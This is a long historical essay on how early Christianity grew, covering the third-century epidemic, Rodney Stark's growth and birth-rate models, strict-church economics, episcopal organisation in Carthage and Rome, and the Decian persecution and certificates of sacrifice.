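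The contrast between brave Christians and cowardly pagans also draws on earlier writing. Dionysius quotes Thucydides, whose account of the plague at Athens in the fifth century BC was familiar to educated Greeks. DeVore finds further echoes of older plague stories, including a rare Greek word for nursing that the historian Diodorus had used of Carthaginian soldiers who refused to nurse the sick. Thucydides described Athenians who visited sick friends out of a sense of honour and died as a result, but Dionysius mentions no such exceptions among the pagans of Alexandria. Eusebius, who chose the extracts from Dionysius, is known to have cut and occasionally altered other writers' words to suit his argument.

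The reports that Christians nursed the sick are credible, because Cyprian and Dionysius were addressing people who had lived through the epidemic and would have known if no Christian had gone near the sick. The claim that every pagan ran away is much weaker. *The “Plague of Cyprian”* (Huebner 2021) cites Roman historians who say that the non-Christian emperors Gallus and Volusianus became popular by arranging burials for even the poorest victims in Rome. Dionysius mentions in another letter that Alexandria, whose city council was also not Christian, had a public grain ration.

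### The disease and the number of deaths

Historians paid little attention to this epidemic until the historian Kyle Harper collected the evidence in *Pandemics and passages to late antiquity* (2015). In *Another eyewitness to the plague described by Cyprian* (2016), he counted at least six contemporary witnesses and six other independent lines of evidence. He believes that the disease reached Alexandria from Ethiopia by 249. He argues that the disease and a severe drought together did more than the Gothic and Persian invasions to bring the empire close to collapse. In *The Old Age of the World*, a chapter of *The Fate of Rome* (2017), he adds that Christianity made "uncanny strides" in the same generation, citing the Christian burials in the catacombs of Rome.

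Huebner disagrees with Harper about the route, date and scale of the epidemic. She thinks the disease entered the empire with the Gothic invasions across the Danube in 251 or 252, and that Dionysius wrote his Easter letter in 263, after several waves of the disease. DeVore prefers a date around 250 for the letter. The dispute also affects the history of persecution, because Harper connects the epidemic with Decius's order to sacrifice, whereas Huebner argues that no one mentions the disease until after Decius's death.

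One late and unreliable ancient source puts deaths at 5,000 a day in Rome and the cities of Greece. Dionysius says that Alexandria's grain register, which now included everyone from 14 to 80, had fewer names than it once had for people aged 40 to 70 alone. In a normal ancient population the wider age group would be more than twice as large as the narrower one, so if Dionysius was right, the city must have lost over half its people to death or flight.

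Egypt's papyri don't show a disaster on that scale in the countryside. Huebner found no securely dated papyrus that mentions this epidemic, although several mention the earlier one that began in the 160s. About a thousand documents from 249 to 268 survive from a large estate in the Fayum, south-west of modern Cairo, and she sees no sign in them of a shortage of people or an economic crisis. Two private letters from third-century Egypt describe symptoms like Cyprian's, so the disease may have reached the countryside without killing as many people as Harper supposes.

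Nobody knows what the disease was. World History Encyclopedia's *Plague of Cyprian, 250-270 CE* lists typhus, cholera, smallpox, measles and anthrax among past suggestions. Bubonic plague is unlikely because no witness mentions swellings. Harper favours a viral haemorrhagic fever, the type of disease that includes Ebola.

Stark's argument about nursing depends partly on what the disease was. If most victims died of dehydration, as people do from cholera, a neighbour who brought clean water and food could have saved many lives. If the disease spread through body fluids, as Ebola does, the people who washed and embraced the dead would have been the most likely to catch it. Dionysius's description of carers dying one after another fits a disease like Ebola at least as well as one like cholera, so Christians may have died at a higher rate than pagans who kept away.

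### Stark's model city

Stark's first claim is that nursing kept more Christians alive. He relied on the historian William McNeill, who had argued that food, water and attention can greatly reduce deaths in an epidemic, even without medicine. Stark then imagined a city of 10,000 people, 40 of them Christians, in which the epidemic killed 10% of the Christians and 30% of the pagans.

Before the epidemic there was one Christian for every 249 pagans. Afterwards 36 Christians and 6,972 pagans were left, or one Christian for every 194 pagans. Although there were fewer Christians, the ratio of Christians to pagans had risen by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29.

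Growth by a factor of 1.29 is a small part of the 6,300-fold growth that Stark had to explain. At 40% per decade, it took only seven and a half years. Two epidemics with this effect would have given a factor of 1.65, or about 15 years of ordinary growth in a period of 260 years.

Even that estimate depends on a threefold difference in death rates. If the epidemic killed 5% of Christians and 15% of pagans, the factor would be 1.12. If it killed the same share of both, there would be no gain. Nobody counted the deaths in each group. Cyprian's account supports equal death rates, since he had to reassure Christians who were upset that the disease attacked them "equally with the heathens". Dionysius claimed that it hit the pagans harder, but he also thought they were suffering God's punishment.

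Stark's second claim is that an epidemic breaks up families and friendships, and that if pagans die or flee in greater numbers than Christians, the survivors will have proportionately more Christian friends. His death rates alone, however, produce only a slight change. A pagan with ten close friends, one of them Christian, would be left with an average of 6.3 pagan friends and 0.9 Christian friends, which raises the Christian share from 10% to 12.5%.

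For nursing to have had a larger effect, Christians must have made new friends through it. A man whose family had died or run away, and whom strangers from the church had fed for two weeks, would have had good reason to trust them. This is the most convincing explanation of how an epidemic could have produced converts, and it fits what researchers have found about conversion in modern movements. But it works only if Christians nursed pagans as well as each other, and Pontius is the main source for that.

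It also weakens Stark's first claim. The more pagans the Christians saved, the smaller the gap between the two death rates.

The third claim is that Christianity explained the disaster better. In Stark's view, pagan priests and philosophers could offer little explanation beyond the anger of the gods or blind chance, while Christians believed that the dead had gone to a better life. Cyprian told them so in *On the Mortality*. Scourfield, a classicist who has studied it as a work of consolation, thinks it was probably a sermon first. Cyprian describes the epidemic as a test of faith and tells his listeners to be glad for the dead. He says that the girls who died had escaped the danger of rape in a future persecution, and the boys the temptations of youth.

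However, Cyprian was preaching because many of his people were not comforted. He scolded Christians who trembled, clung to life or doubted God's promises, and he answered others who resented the disease because it might deprive them of martyrdom. Epidemics could also turn frightened people against the church, since some pagans were satisfied with the explanation that Christians were to blame. In another work, Cyprian replied to Demetrianus, who blamed the wars, famines and epidemics on Christians' refusal to worship the gods. The philosopher Porphyry, who lived in Rome at the time, wrote that the long sickness in the city was no surprise, since Asclepius and the other gods no longer helped people now that they honoured Jesus.

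One contemporary, Cyprian, says that the epidemic made converts. In a list of its good effects, he writes that through fear of death the lukewarm become keen, deserters return and "the heathens are constrained to believe". He gives no numbers, and he attributes the conversions to fear rather than to gratitude for nursing. The deserters were probably Christians who had sacrificed to the gods under Decius a year or two earlier and now wanted to die within the church.

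The catacomb burials that Harper mentions don't prove that an epidemic sped up the growth of Christianity. If the number of Christians grew 40% per decade, it would have nearly quadrupled between 250 and 290, so Christian graves would have become much more common without any epidemic.

### Charity and Julian's complaint

The second-century satirist Lucian supports what Christians said about their own generosity. He describes a swindler called Peregrinus who joined the Christians in Palestine and went to prison for it. The Christians brought him meals, bribed the guards to let them sleep beside him, and collected money for him as far away as Asia Minor. Because Lucian thought them fools, his account is good evidence that they looked after their own people.

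The emperor Julian was raised as a Christian but tried to revive the traditional cults. In his *Letter to Arsacius*, the high priest of Galatia in central Asia Minor, he says that kindness to strangers, care for graves and a show of holy living had done most to spread "atheism", by which he meant Christianity. He adds that the Galileans, as he called the Christians, fed "not only their own poor but ours as well", while the pagans did nothing for theirs.

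The emperor Julian tried to counter Christianity's growth by copying its charity. He ordered hostels in every city and an annual allowance for Galatia of 30,000 *modii* of grain and a quantity of wine. A fifth was for poor people who served the pagan priests, and the rest was for travellers and beggars. At the Roman ration of five *modii* per man per month, the remaining 24,000 *modii* would have fed about 400 people for a year. A century earlier, the church of Rome had supported more than 1,500 people without imperial help.

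Historians often quote this letter, but Julian may not have written it. Peter Van Nuffelen argued that it is a forgery in *Deux fausses lettres de Julien l'Apostat* ("Two false letters of Julian the Apostate", 2002). Jean Bouffartigue and another scholar have since defended the letter's authenticity. If Van Nuffelen is right, the most famous pagan tribute to Christian charity could have been written by a Christian.

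Julian makes the same basic claim elsewhere, so it doesn't depend on this letter. His *Fragment of a letter to a priest* says that when the priests neglected the poor, the Galileans noticed and took up philanthropy, and by it led very many people into atheism. He compares them to kidnappers who lure children on board a ship with cake and then sell them as slaves. Julian may have exaggerated how many converts charity won in order to shame his own priests, but as an opponent of Christianity he is unlikely to have invented them.

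Julian was writing in the early 360s, however, after Christian emperors had given the churches money, land and grain for half a century. The churches could by then feed far more people than Cyprian could. Julian's evidence is therefore good for his own time but much weaker for the 250s. For the earlier period, the case that charity won converts depends on Christian authors and on the likelihood that poor people noticed which of their neighbours ate regularly.

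### Infanticide and the surplus of women

Greek and Roman law let a father refuse to raise a newborn. Families killed some of these babies and left others in the open, where they died or strangers picked them up, often to raise as slaves. Stark thought that parents killed or abandoned girls far more often than boys, which he estimated left 130 men for every 100 women, according to Astral Codex Ten. Stark added that abortion, contraception and men's reluctance to marry held births down further. In 131 BC a Roman official proposed making marriage compulsory, and Augustus later penalized people who stayed single or childless.

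Christians adopted the Jewish ban on infanticide. The *Didache*, a Christian manual from around 100, forbids both abortion and the killing of newborns, and the second-century writer Athenagoras called both murder. If Christians kept these rules, they raised more daughters than pagans did. Stark also believed that more women than men converted, because the church condemned husbands' adultery as well as wives' and let widows stay unmarried. He argued that the church therefore had more women than men, and that some of these women married pagans and brought their husbands, or at least their children, into the church.

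His most striking evidence for infanticide comes from Delphi in Greece, where scholars used inscriptions to reconstruct about 600 families. Only six had raised more than one daughter. Either Delphi was dying out or, much more probably, families left daughters out of the inscriptions. To replace itself, a population needs on average one daughter who grows up for every woman. With so few families raising two, nearly every other family would have had to raise one, and hardly any couples could have been childless or had only sons.

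Stark cited a church inventory as evidence that women outnumbered men among early Christians. In 303, during the Great Persecution, officials searched the church at Cirta in North Africa and listed 82 women's tunics but only 16 men's. Astral Codex Ten objects that the difference is too large to reflect the membership of even a mostly female church. The clothes were probably for the poor, and because churches supported many widows, most would have been women's clothes whatever the balance in the congregation. Stark's other count is from Paul's letter to the Romans, where the people Paul names include slightly more men than women. Stark inferred a female majority from the number of prominent women, assuming that men found it easier to become prominent.

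In the *Journal of Early Christian Studies* in 1998, Elizabeth Castelli, a historian of early Christianity, objected that Stark, in his argument about women, took what ancient men wrote about women as plain descriptions of women's lives. She also criticized the theory behind his account, which assumes that converts weigh costs and benefits. Her first objection is serious. Celsus, for example, was trying to show that Christianity appealed to the ignorant when he said that Christians recruited women and children. A church manual's ban on abortion shows what its author wanted, and perhaps that some members had abortions.

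Callistus, bishop of Rome around 220, allowed well-born Christian women to live with slaves or poor free men as if they were married. Stark cites this as evidence that there were too few Christian men of the women's own class. The report comes from Callistus's bitter rival Hippolytus, who adds that some of these women took drugs or bound themselves tightly to end their pregnancies. If his account is reliable evidence of a shortage of husbands, it is also evidence of abortion among Christians.

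Christians also had practices that reduced births. Paul thought it better to stay single, and the churches honoured virgins and supported widows who did not remarry. Christian girls were only a third as likely as other Roman girls to marry before 13, according to the figures Stark used. Marrying later probably improved their health, but it can hardly have given them many more children, since girls under 13 seldom conceive.

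### What births could contribute

Births alone could not have produced growth of 40% per decade. Astral Codex Ten calculates that over a thirty-year generation, Christians would have needed about three times as many children as pagans. Because so many children died, keeping the empire's population steady took between four and six births per woman. If pagan women averaged five births, Christian women would have needed to average almost 14.

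Christians may have had a smaller advantage, which can be estimated from Stark's own ratio of 130 men for every 100 women. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so parents would have had to kill or abandon about one girl in five to produce that ratio by their choices alone. Christians who had just as many births but raised every girl would have had 24% more mothers in each generation. That would mean growth of about 0.7% a year, roughly a fifth of the 3.4% that Stark's curve requires. The true gain was probably smaller, because some abandoned girls survived and because a mother who breastfed another daughter would usually have conceived her next child later.

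For births to exceed deaths by 0.5% a year, women would have needed to average nearly six births instead of five. A 1% surplus would have required between six and seven. The table shows the share of Christian growth that each surplus would have supplied if all the children remained Christians.

| Growth per decade | Share from births, surplus of 0.5% a year | Share from births, surplus of 1% a year |
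|---|---|---|
| 40% (Stark) | 15% | 30% |
| 34% (Ehrman, 100 to 300) | 17% | 34% |
| 26% (Ehrman, 300 to 400) | 22% | 43% |

A surplus of 1% a year is high for a period when perhaps half of all children died before they grew up, and it was even harder to achieve in cities. Astral Codex Ten points out that disease killed townspeople faster than they could replace themselves, so towns depended on migrants from the villages. Christians in a large city may have needed an advantage in births just to keep their numbers steady. That advantage could still have raised their share of the population, but only until more pagans arrived from the countryside.

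At Stark's rate, at least 70% of the growth had to come from conversion if births exceeded deaths by no more than 1% a year, and 85% if the surplus was 0.5%. A 1% surplus would have added only one member a year to a congregation of 100.

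## Strict membership and bishops in Rome and Carthage around 250

Most of the church's growth had to come from converts, and around 250 a convert could wait years to become a full member. The most detailed description of the process is in the *Apostolic Tradition*, the manual that Kreider used as evidence of long training. It is often called *The Apostolic Tradition of Hippolytus of Rome* in English, but the evidence for his authorship is weak. *Hippolytus and the Apostolic Tradition* (Baldovin, 2003) traces the attribution to the remains of a statue found in Rome in 1551. The archaeologist who found it thought it showed a third-century bishop called Hippolytus, because the base carries a list of books, some of which ancient writers credit to a man of that name. One item on the list looks like the title "Apostolic Tradition", and in 1910 a scholar matched it to this manual, whose manuscripts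 have no title or author's name. The statue most probably represents a woman, and Baldovin concludes that nobody can assign the manual's rules with any certainty to third-century Rome.

Cyprian's letters are safer evidence, because he was bishop of Carthage only from 249 to 258. They support the manual on some points.

### Admission, penance and giving

In the manual, sponsors bring a newcomer to the teachers and vouch for him. The teachers ask why he has come, what work he does, whether he has a wife and whether he is a slave. A slave with a Christian master needs the master's permission and good opinion. Actors, charioteers, gladiators, pagan priests, astrologers and city magistrates have to give up their work or leave, and anyone who goes to the games has to stop going or leave. A sculptor can stay if he stops making idols. A schoolteacher, whose lessons were full of references to the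 gods, should preferably stop teaching, but can continue if he has no other trade. A soldier must refuse to execute anyone or take the military oath, though refusing would have been hard in the Roman army.

Instruction lasts three years, though good conduct can shorten it. During this time learners pray apart from the baptized and do not exchange the kiss of peace, "for their kiss is not yet pure". Before baptism their sponsors testify again, about whether they have honoured the widows and visited the sick. The learners fast on Friday and stay awake on Saturday night. At cockcrow they renounce Satan, go naked into the water, and answer three questions about what they believe, receiving baptism after each answer. Only then can they share the Eucharist, the sacred meal of bread and wine.

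Cyprian enforced at least one of these bans. In *Epistle 60*, he advised another African bishop, Euchratius, about an actor who had apparently left the stage but still trained boys for it. Cyprian ruled that the man could not take communion unless he stopped teaching. If the man pleaded poverty, the church could feed him, frugally, along with the others it supported. If Euchratius's church couldn't afford this, the man could move to Carthage and receive food and clothing there.

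Members who committed a grave sin, such as adultery or idolatry, lost communion and had to do penance in public. Tertullian describes penitents in sackcloth and ashes who knelt before the clergy and begged the whole congregation to pray for them. The bishop decided when to readmit them, but ordinary members sometimes objected. Cyprian, in *To Cornelius, Concerning Fortunatus and Felicissimus, or Against the Heretics*, told the bishop of Rome in 252 that he could scarcely persuade his people to readmit some who had joined a rival group. He added that one or two whom he had readmitted over the congregation's protests had turned out worse than before.

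Members also paid for the church. Justin describes a collection every Sunday and Tertullian a monthly one, and both say that people gave only what they wished. The money went to orphans, the sick, old people who could not leave the house, and burials for the poor. In 253, after raiders had carried off Christians in Numidia, west of Carthage, Cyprian sent 100,000 sesterces towards their ransom with his letter *To the Numidian Bishops, on the Redemption of Their Brethren from Captivity*. In Pliny's time a man needed property worth that much to sit on the town council of Como. Prices had risen since, but 100,000 sesterces was still a large sum for the Christians of one city to collect. Cyprian enclosed a list of the donors' names so that the Numidian churches could pray for them.

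### Iannaccone's theory of strict churches

The American economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in the 1990s that demands such as bans and long waits can strengthen a church, because the people they put off are mostly those who would have contributed little.

A church's members produce much of what it offers, such as relief for the poor, nursing, companionship and lively worship. Economists call this a club good because only members enjoy it and its value depends on how much they contribute. Each member can gain by free riding, which means enjoying it without contributing. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) explains that free riders weaken a group, so a church that sheds them can offer the others more. Effort is hard to measure, so the church instead demands something visible that makes members look strange to outsiders, such as wearing odd clothing or staying away from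 the theatre.

Carvalho (2018), in *Religious Clubs*, distinguishes two effects of such demands. Screening keeps out people who would contribute little, while substitution leads those who stay to contribute more because they have fewer other ways to spend their time and money. A Carthaginian who gave up the games, for example, had more time and money to give to the church.

Suppose a church has 100 members, 50 committed and 50 half-hearted. Each member receives a benefit worth 10 times the share of members who contribute, and each contributor gives up 4. Only the committed contribute, so everyone receives 5. The committed have a net gain of 1, while the half-hearted keep all 5.

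The church then adds a rule that makes its members look strange to their neighbours. This stigma lowers a committed member's payoff by 2, perhaps because most of his friends are Christians, and a half-hearted member's by 11. Since the benefit can never exceed 10, the half-hearted do better by leaving. All 50 remaining members contribute, so each receives 10, less 4 for contributing and 2 for stigma, which leaves 4.

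A milder rule would make things worse. If the burden of stigma on half-hearted members were 6 instead of 11, some would leave, and the share of contributors would rise until the benefit reached 6. The 33 half-hearted members still there would then have no reason to leave or to contribute.

| Stigma for the half-hearted | Members | Share who contribute | Net benefit, committed | Net benefit, half-hearted |
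|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 83 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 50 | 100% | 4 | (all have left) |

The strict rule makes the remaining members better off but halves the church's membership. At 40% growth per decade, the church would need about 21 years to regain its former size. Strictness therefore helps a church grow only if the smaller, more committed group then recruits faster or loses fewer people than the larger one would have.

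The example also assumes that committed members are generous. In a church of 50, one person's contribution raises his own benefit by only 0.2 and costs him 4, so he needs some other reason to give. Christians expected a reward in heaven, and being on Cyprian's list of donors also brought recognition.

Some modern evidence supports the theory. Carvalho describes an experiment by Aimone and colleagues in which each player divided money between a private investment and a common fund. Players who chose to join groups that taxed private investment did better, mainly because less cooperative players stayed away. Sosis and Bressler found that nineteenth-century religious communes were stricter than secular ones and lasted far longer.

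In the third century, the everyday equivalent of the stigma was what Kinzig calls marginalization. Neighbours shut Christians out of opportunities and privileges, and Christians refused to take part in much of the life around them. He thinks this was almost constant. Christian writers refused to attend the games for religious reasons and did not present the refusal as a way of selecting members, but the theory doesn't require anyone to have intended this effect.

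### How strict were the members?

In the worked example, the strict rule removes every half-hearted member, but it had clearly not done so in Carthage by 250. According to Cyprian, most of the city's Christians were willing to sacrifice when Decius ordered his subjects to do so.

The fact that Christians sacrificed when the emperor threatened them is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. Someone who had given to the collection for ten years might still have burned incense to avoid prison or torture, and many who sacrificed immediately tried to get back into the church. Their response to the threat shows how much they would risk for their membership, but not how much they had contributed in ordinary years.

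Better evidence comes from before and after the persecution. Around 200, Tertullian complained of Christians in Carthage who celebrated the Saturnalia and the New Year, hung wreaths and lamps on their doors in the emperor's honour, and swore by the gods so that nobody would notice their faith. In second-century Rome, a group around a woman named Marcellina honoured images of Christ alongside those of Pythagoras, Plato and Aristotle. Martial, bishop of Emerita in Spain, attended his club's banquets for years and buried his sons in its tombs among non-Christians. A council in Carthage approved his removal in 254, partly for this and partly because he had obtained a certificate of sacrifice.

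One can argue from cases like these that most non-Jews who turned to Christ before Constantine never abandoned their old gods. On this view, exclusive worship was the ideal of a few writers, which modern historians have mistaken for normal practice. Many people could have understood Christ as another son of Jupiter, like Hercules or the twins Castor and Pollux. Ceiling mosaics in a Roman tomb show a figure, probably Christ, driving the sun god's chariot. Such people may also have found it easy to deny in court that they were Christians, since many of them perhaps never used the name.

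The cases show that mixed worship existed, including among clergy, but not that it was usual. Some cases are doubtful. The donor of a small altar to Jupiter from second-century Rome, for example, described himself as fearing "the Lord", but a Jew or a god-fearer could have done the same. The Christians whom Tertullian criticized defended taking part in the festivals by saying that it kept outsiders from speaking ill of the faith, so they had probably heard that Christians should avoid other gods. The congregation at Emerita also replaced Martial, although he still had followers and still called himself a bishop.

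A church with strict rules and many lax members may have been better able to grow than a uniformly strict one. Carvalho reports the economist Michael McBride's argument that people learn to value a religious group by taking part in it, so a group has to let newcomers take part before they contribute much. The long period of instruction allowed this, since learners could hear the teaching and make friends among the members while the church withheld the Eucharist.

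The split at Carthage in 252 provides a rough test of how much strictness helped. Three men claimed to be the city's bishop, and their parties differed over how easily Christians who had sacrificed could return. Fortunatus's party was the most lenient. Maximus represented Novatian, a Roman priest who refused to readmit them at all, and Cyprian took a position between the two. Cyprian says that nearly all of Fortunatus's supporters left him as soon as he became bishop and were returning to Cyprian's church daily. Novatian's church survived for centuries but remained much smaller than the one it had left. Cyprian's moderate party won, although moderate strictness gives the worst result in the worked example.

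In *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, Makowsky (2010) identifies this as a general weakness of the theory, which accounts well for very strict groups but less well for those that demand a moderate sacrifice. At Carthage, Cyprian also had an advantage unrelated to strictness, since bishops elsewhere recognized him and rejected his rivals.

### One bishop for each city

Rome may not have had a single bishop until late in the second century. Baldovin summarizes Peter Lampe, who argued that before Victor (189–199) the city's Christians belonged to separate house churches, each with its own council of presbyters. They spoke several languages and had no room large enough for everyone. One presbyter wrote to churches in other cities on behalf of them all. Allen Brent, building on Lampe, thinks that some of these groups accepted a single bishop only in the middle of the third century.

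Brent's reconstruction suggests that expulsion became a serious punishment only when a single bishop controlled admission for the whole city. Before then, an expelled member could simply join the group in the next street. Brent thinks Bishop Callistus angered his rival, long known as Hippolytus, mainly by accepting, and even enticing, people whom other house churches had expelled. The usual view is that Callistus angered him by being too lenient with sinners.

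In the manual, the people choose the bishop and visiting bishops lay hands on him. Deacons serve only the bishop, manage the church's business and report to him. By 251 the bishop of Rome had 154 clergy under him, according to Cornelius's list. Cyprian's letters mention monthly payments to the clergy, which he could stop to punish a disobedient cleric.

The bishop also oversaw burials and settled disputes. The church of Rome had its own underground cemetery, still named after Callistus, who managed it before he became bishop. Paul had told the Corinthians not to sue each other before unbelievers, and a third-century manual from Syria tells bishops to hear quarrels on Mondays so that the parties have time to make peace before Sunday. Cyprian described the bishop as the one judge in his church, acting in Christ's place. The bishop could thus give a Christian help in old age, a grave and a legal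 settlement, and could also withhold them.

### Letters between Carthage and Rome

In 251 two men, Cornelius and Novatian, each claimed to be bishop of Rome, and both sides wrote to Carthage. A new bishop normally had only to announce his election by letter. *To Cornelius, About Cyprian's Approval of His Ordination, and Concerning Felicissimus* explains why this time Cyprian also asked for letters from the bishops who had been present when Cornelius took office. Cyprian read Cornelius's announcement aloud to his congregation but refused to read out the accusations Novatian's side had sent.

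The African bishops also sent two colleagues, Caldonius and Fortunatus, to investigate, and agreed to leave the matter open until the two men reported. The clergy at Hadrumetum, a port south of Carthage, had not heard of this decision and wrote to Cornelius as bishop. After Cyprian visited them, they addressed their letters to Rome's presbyters and deacons instead. Cornelius complained about the change, and Cyprian assured him in *To Cornelius, Concerning Polycarp the Adrumetine* that nobody had meant any contempt. Once the reports were in, Cyprian had bishops all over the province write to Cornelius to recognize him. He also briefed Christians who were about to sail to Rome, so that they would not cause offence there.

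In 252 Cornelius in turn had to deal with a rival bishop from Carthage. Felicissimus, a Carthaginian whom the African bishops had expelled, sailed to Rome with letters from the rival, Fortunatus (not the envoy of the year before), and threatened to read them out in public if Cornelius would not accept them. According to Cyprian, Felicissimus claimed that 25 bishops had attended Fortunatus's consecration, when there had been only five, all of them expelled from the church. Cyprian had sent his own account with an acolyte, a junior cleric, but contrary winds or a wait for other letters delayed the man, and Felicissimus reached Rome first. Cornelius turned Felicissimus away, but the threats shook him. Cyprian sent Cornelius a long and rather impatient letter and asked him to read it to the Roman clergy and people.

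By then the Africans had made such tricks harder by sending Cornelius the names of the legitimate bishops in their region, so that he would know whom to write to and whose letters to accept. Cyprian said that anyone else who wrote as a bishop had sacrificed, obtained a certificate or joined the heretics. Individual bishops also needed to show which side they were on. In *Epistle LI*, Cyprian acknowledges a letter from his colleague Antonianus, who had asked him to forward a copy to Cornelius as proof that Antonianus rejected Novatian.

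Ordinary Christian travellers also relied on letters from their bishops, which got them communion, and often lodging, in cities where nobody knew them. Hosts needed some such check on strangers, since in Lucian's account Peregrinus had lived well off Christians who took him at his word.

### Councils and the quarrel with Stephen

Bishops settled larger questions at councils. Some years before Cyprian took office, 90 bishops met to condemn Privatus, the bishop of Lambaesis in Numidia. The best-documented council met at Carthage on 1 September 256, according to *Council of Carthage (AD 256)*. The heading of an English translation of the record, *The Seventh Council of Carthage under Cyprian*, gives the year as 258, which must be wrong because Stephen, the bishop of Rome whose ruling the council resisted, died in 257. The record contains the opinions of 87 bishops, two of whom were absent and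 voted through a colleague. Presbyters, deacons and many lay people also attended.

Bishops had to decide whether people baptized by heretics needed a new baptism when they joined the church. Stephen, the bishop of Rome, said no and appealed to custom. The African bishops all said yes. One of them, Libosus of Vaga, remarked that Christ had called himself the truth, not the custom.

Cyprian opened the meeting by saying that none of those present set himself up as a "bishop of bishops", and that each had the right to his own judgment. The remark was aimed at Stephen, who had tried to make the Africans follow Rome. A bishop in Asia Minor wrote that Stephen would not even receive the Africans' envoys. The two sides never settled the dispute. Stephen died in 257, the Romans executed Cyprian in 258, and the churches resumed friendly relations while each kept its own practice.

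### A state within the state?

Gibbon thought that the church had gradually formed an independent state in the heart of the empire. By 250 it did have officials in many cities, regular revenue, courts, and clergy who carried its letters. It could also function for a time without its leaders. After Fabian, the bishop of Rome, died in the persecution of 250, the presbyters ran the church there for more than a year and wrote to Carthage about its affairs. According to Peter Iver Kaufman, a historian of Christianity, they were dismayed to hear that Cyprian, the bishop of Carthage, had gone into hiding.

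But the church had no means of making a bishop obey, so it was more like a loose federation than a state. Cyprian held that Christians must bring charges before their own bishop, where the offence took place, and that Felicissimus should not have appealed to Rome. Yet in the same letter he called Rome the chief church and the source of the bishops' unity. Others took advantage of this uncertainty. Basilides, a Spanish bishop who lost his post at the same time as Martial, went to Rome and won Stephen's support. The bishop of Lyons asked Cyprian for help against a neighbour who had shut out Christians who had sacrificed. Bishops had influence over one another mainly because they could refuse to exchange letters or share communion, and a bishop with enough friends could survive that.

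Even so, emperors had reason to take the church seriously. Cyprian claimed in his letter to Antonianus that Decius would rather have heard of a rival emperor than of a new bishop in Rome. Cyprian was praising Cornelius's courage and surely exaggerated. But an organization with a known leader in each city was a much easier target than scattered believers, since a few dozen arrests could reach the men who controlled its money and membership.

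An emperor could also use the bishops' network. In 268 a council at Antioch deposed the city's bishop, Paul of Samosata, who refused to leave the church building. His opponents appealed to the non-Christian emperor Aurelian. Eusebius, the only source for the decision, says Aurelian awarded the building to whichever party the bishops of Italy and Rome recognized in their letters.

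## Persecution under Decius and Diocletian, and why it failed

Some twenty years before Aurelian ruled on the church building at Antioch, the emperor Decius ordered everyone in the empire to sacrifice to the gods. No earlier emperor had put Christians everywhere at risk at once. Under Trajan's rule, a governor acted when somebody brought an accusation, so the danger varied from city to city and year to year. Historians generally call this earlier persecution "local and sporadic". *The Maltreatment of Early Christians* cites both the scholar who coined the phrase and Candida Moss, author of *The Myth of Persecution*.

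Frightened or angry neighbours often started the persecution of Christians. In 235, Kinzig reports, people in Cappadocia, in eastern Asia Minor, blamed the Christians for a series of earthquakes. The governor acted against them, but many escaped to a quieter province. In the winter of 248–249 a mob in Alexandria looted Christians' houses and killed several people who refused to recant, and the authorities could not restore order. Yet in the early 230s the Christian theologian Origen had lectured at the court of the emperor's mother. Corke-Webster (2023), in *By whom were early Christians persecuted?*, doubts that religious hatred explains the violence, and argues that scholars have made unexamined assumptions about who was responsible.

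### Decius's order of 249

The text of Decius's edict is lost. Historians reconstruct it from Christian letters and from the certificates of sacrifice that Egyptians obtained to prove they had obeyed. *On the Form and Content of the Certificates of Pagan Sacrifice* (Schubert 2016) counts 46 certificates, at least 34 of them from the village of Theadelphia, where local diggers probably found a single pile of them in the early twentieth century. Nearly all date from June 250.

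One certificate of sacrifice belonged to Aurelius Sakis, who appeared before the village commissioners on 17 June with his children Aion and Heras. In the translation given in Cromwell's *Imperial Decrees, Animal Sacrifices, and Christian Persecution*, he declared that the family had always sacrificed, and that in the commissioners' presence "we have poured a libation and we have eaten of the sacrificial offering". The commissioners, Serenus and Hermas, added that they had seen the family do it. Sakis did not have to name a god, or to curse Christ as Pliny had made suspects do.

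A certificate of sacrifice from the district capital has the number 433 at the top. Schubert explains that clerks glued the certificates together into a roll, so at least 433 people or households had sacrificed there, far more than the likely number of Christians in the town. The certificate's holder, Aurelia Ammonous, was a priestess of the crocodile god Petesouchos. Two scholars have suggested that she was a secret or former Christian, or had Christians in her family, but Rives (1999), in *The Decree of Decius and the Religion of Empire*, finds this strained.

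James Rives, a historian of Roman religion, concludes that Decius's order to sacrifice applied to practically everyone and was not aimed at Christians alone. He thinks Decius probably exempted the Jews, since no source mentions any trouble between them and the commissioners. In his view the order had traditional aims but used a new method, because cities and their priests had always sacrificed on behalf of the people, and now each person had to do so and get a signature for it.

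Robin Lane Fox, another historian of the ancient world, objected that certificates for the whole population would have been a bureaucratic nightmare. Rives replied that the Romans already registered whole provinces for the census, which took about as much work. The surviving certificates favour Rives, because one was issued to a priestess, who probably would not have needed it if officials were checking only suspected Christians.

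Decius had just won the throne in a civil war when he ordered the sacrifice. Nobody knows why he did so, but most historians suppose he was seeking the gods' protection for an unstable empire. Schubert notes that Decius must have known what his order would do to Christians, even if they were not its target.

### Those who sacrificed, and their return

Most Christians seem to have complied. In Carthage a board of five officials supervised the sacrifices in front of the city's main temple, in full view of the neighbours. They gave bread dipped in wine to a girl too young to eat meat. When relatives forced a woman named Bona through the ritual, she cried out that they had done it and she had not, and the authorities exiled her. The bishop of Smyrna sacrificed, and in Alexandria prominent Christians came forward one after another to do the same. Bishop Dionysius mentions fewer than twenty executions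 in connection with Alexandria.

City magistrates could imprison people who refused, but as a rule only the governor could have them executed. Officials did not always want executions. Some accepted a few grains of incense in place of a full sacrifice, others took bribes for certificates, and the prefect of Egypt released a boy of about fifteen who had not given in under torture. Kinzig infers from the small number of executions that Decius wanted to bring Christians back into the common worship rather than destroy them. The pressure faded towards the end of 250, some months before Decius died fighting the Goths.

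The persecution left the churches with many lapsed members, and the North African clergy sorted them by what they had done. The *sacrificati* had made the full sacrifice, the *turificati* had only burned incense, and the *libellatici* had done neither but had obtained a certificate, usually with a bribe. Christians who had suffered for refusing were called confessors, and many people believed they could obtain forgiveness for others. Some confessors in Carthage handed out letters of pardon freely, and several priests accepted them. Cyprian, writing from hiding, saw this as a threat to the bishop's sole right to readmit sinners.

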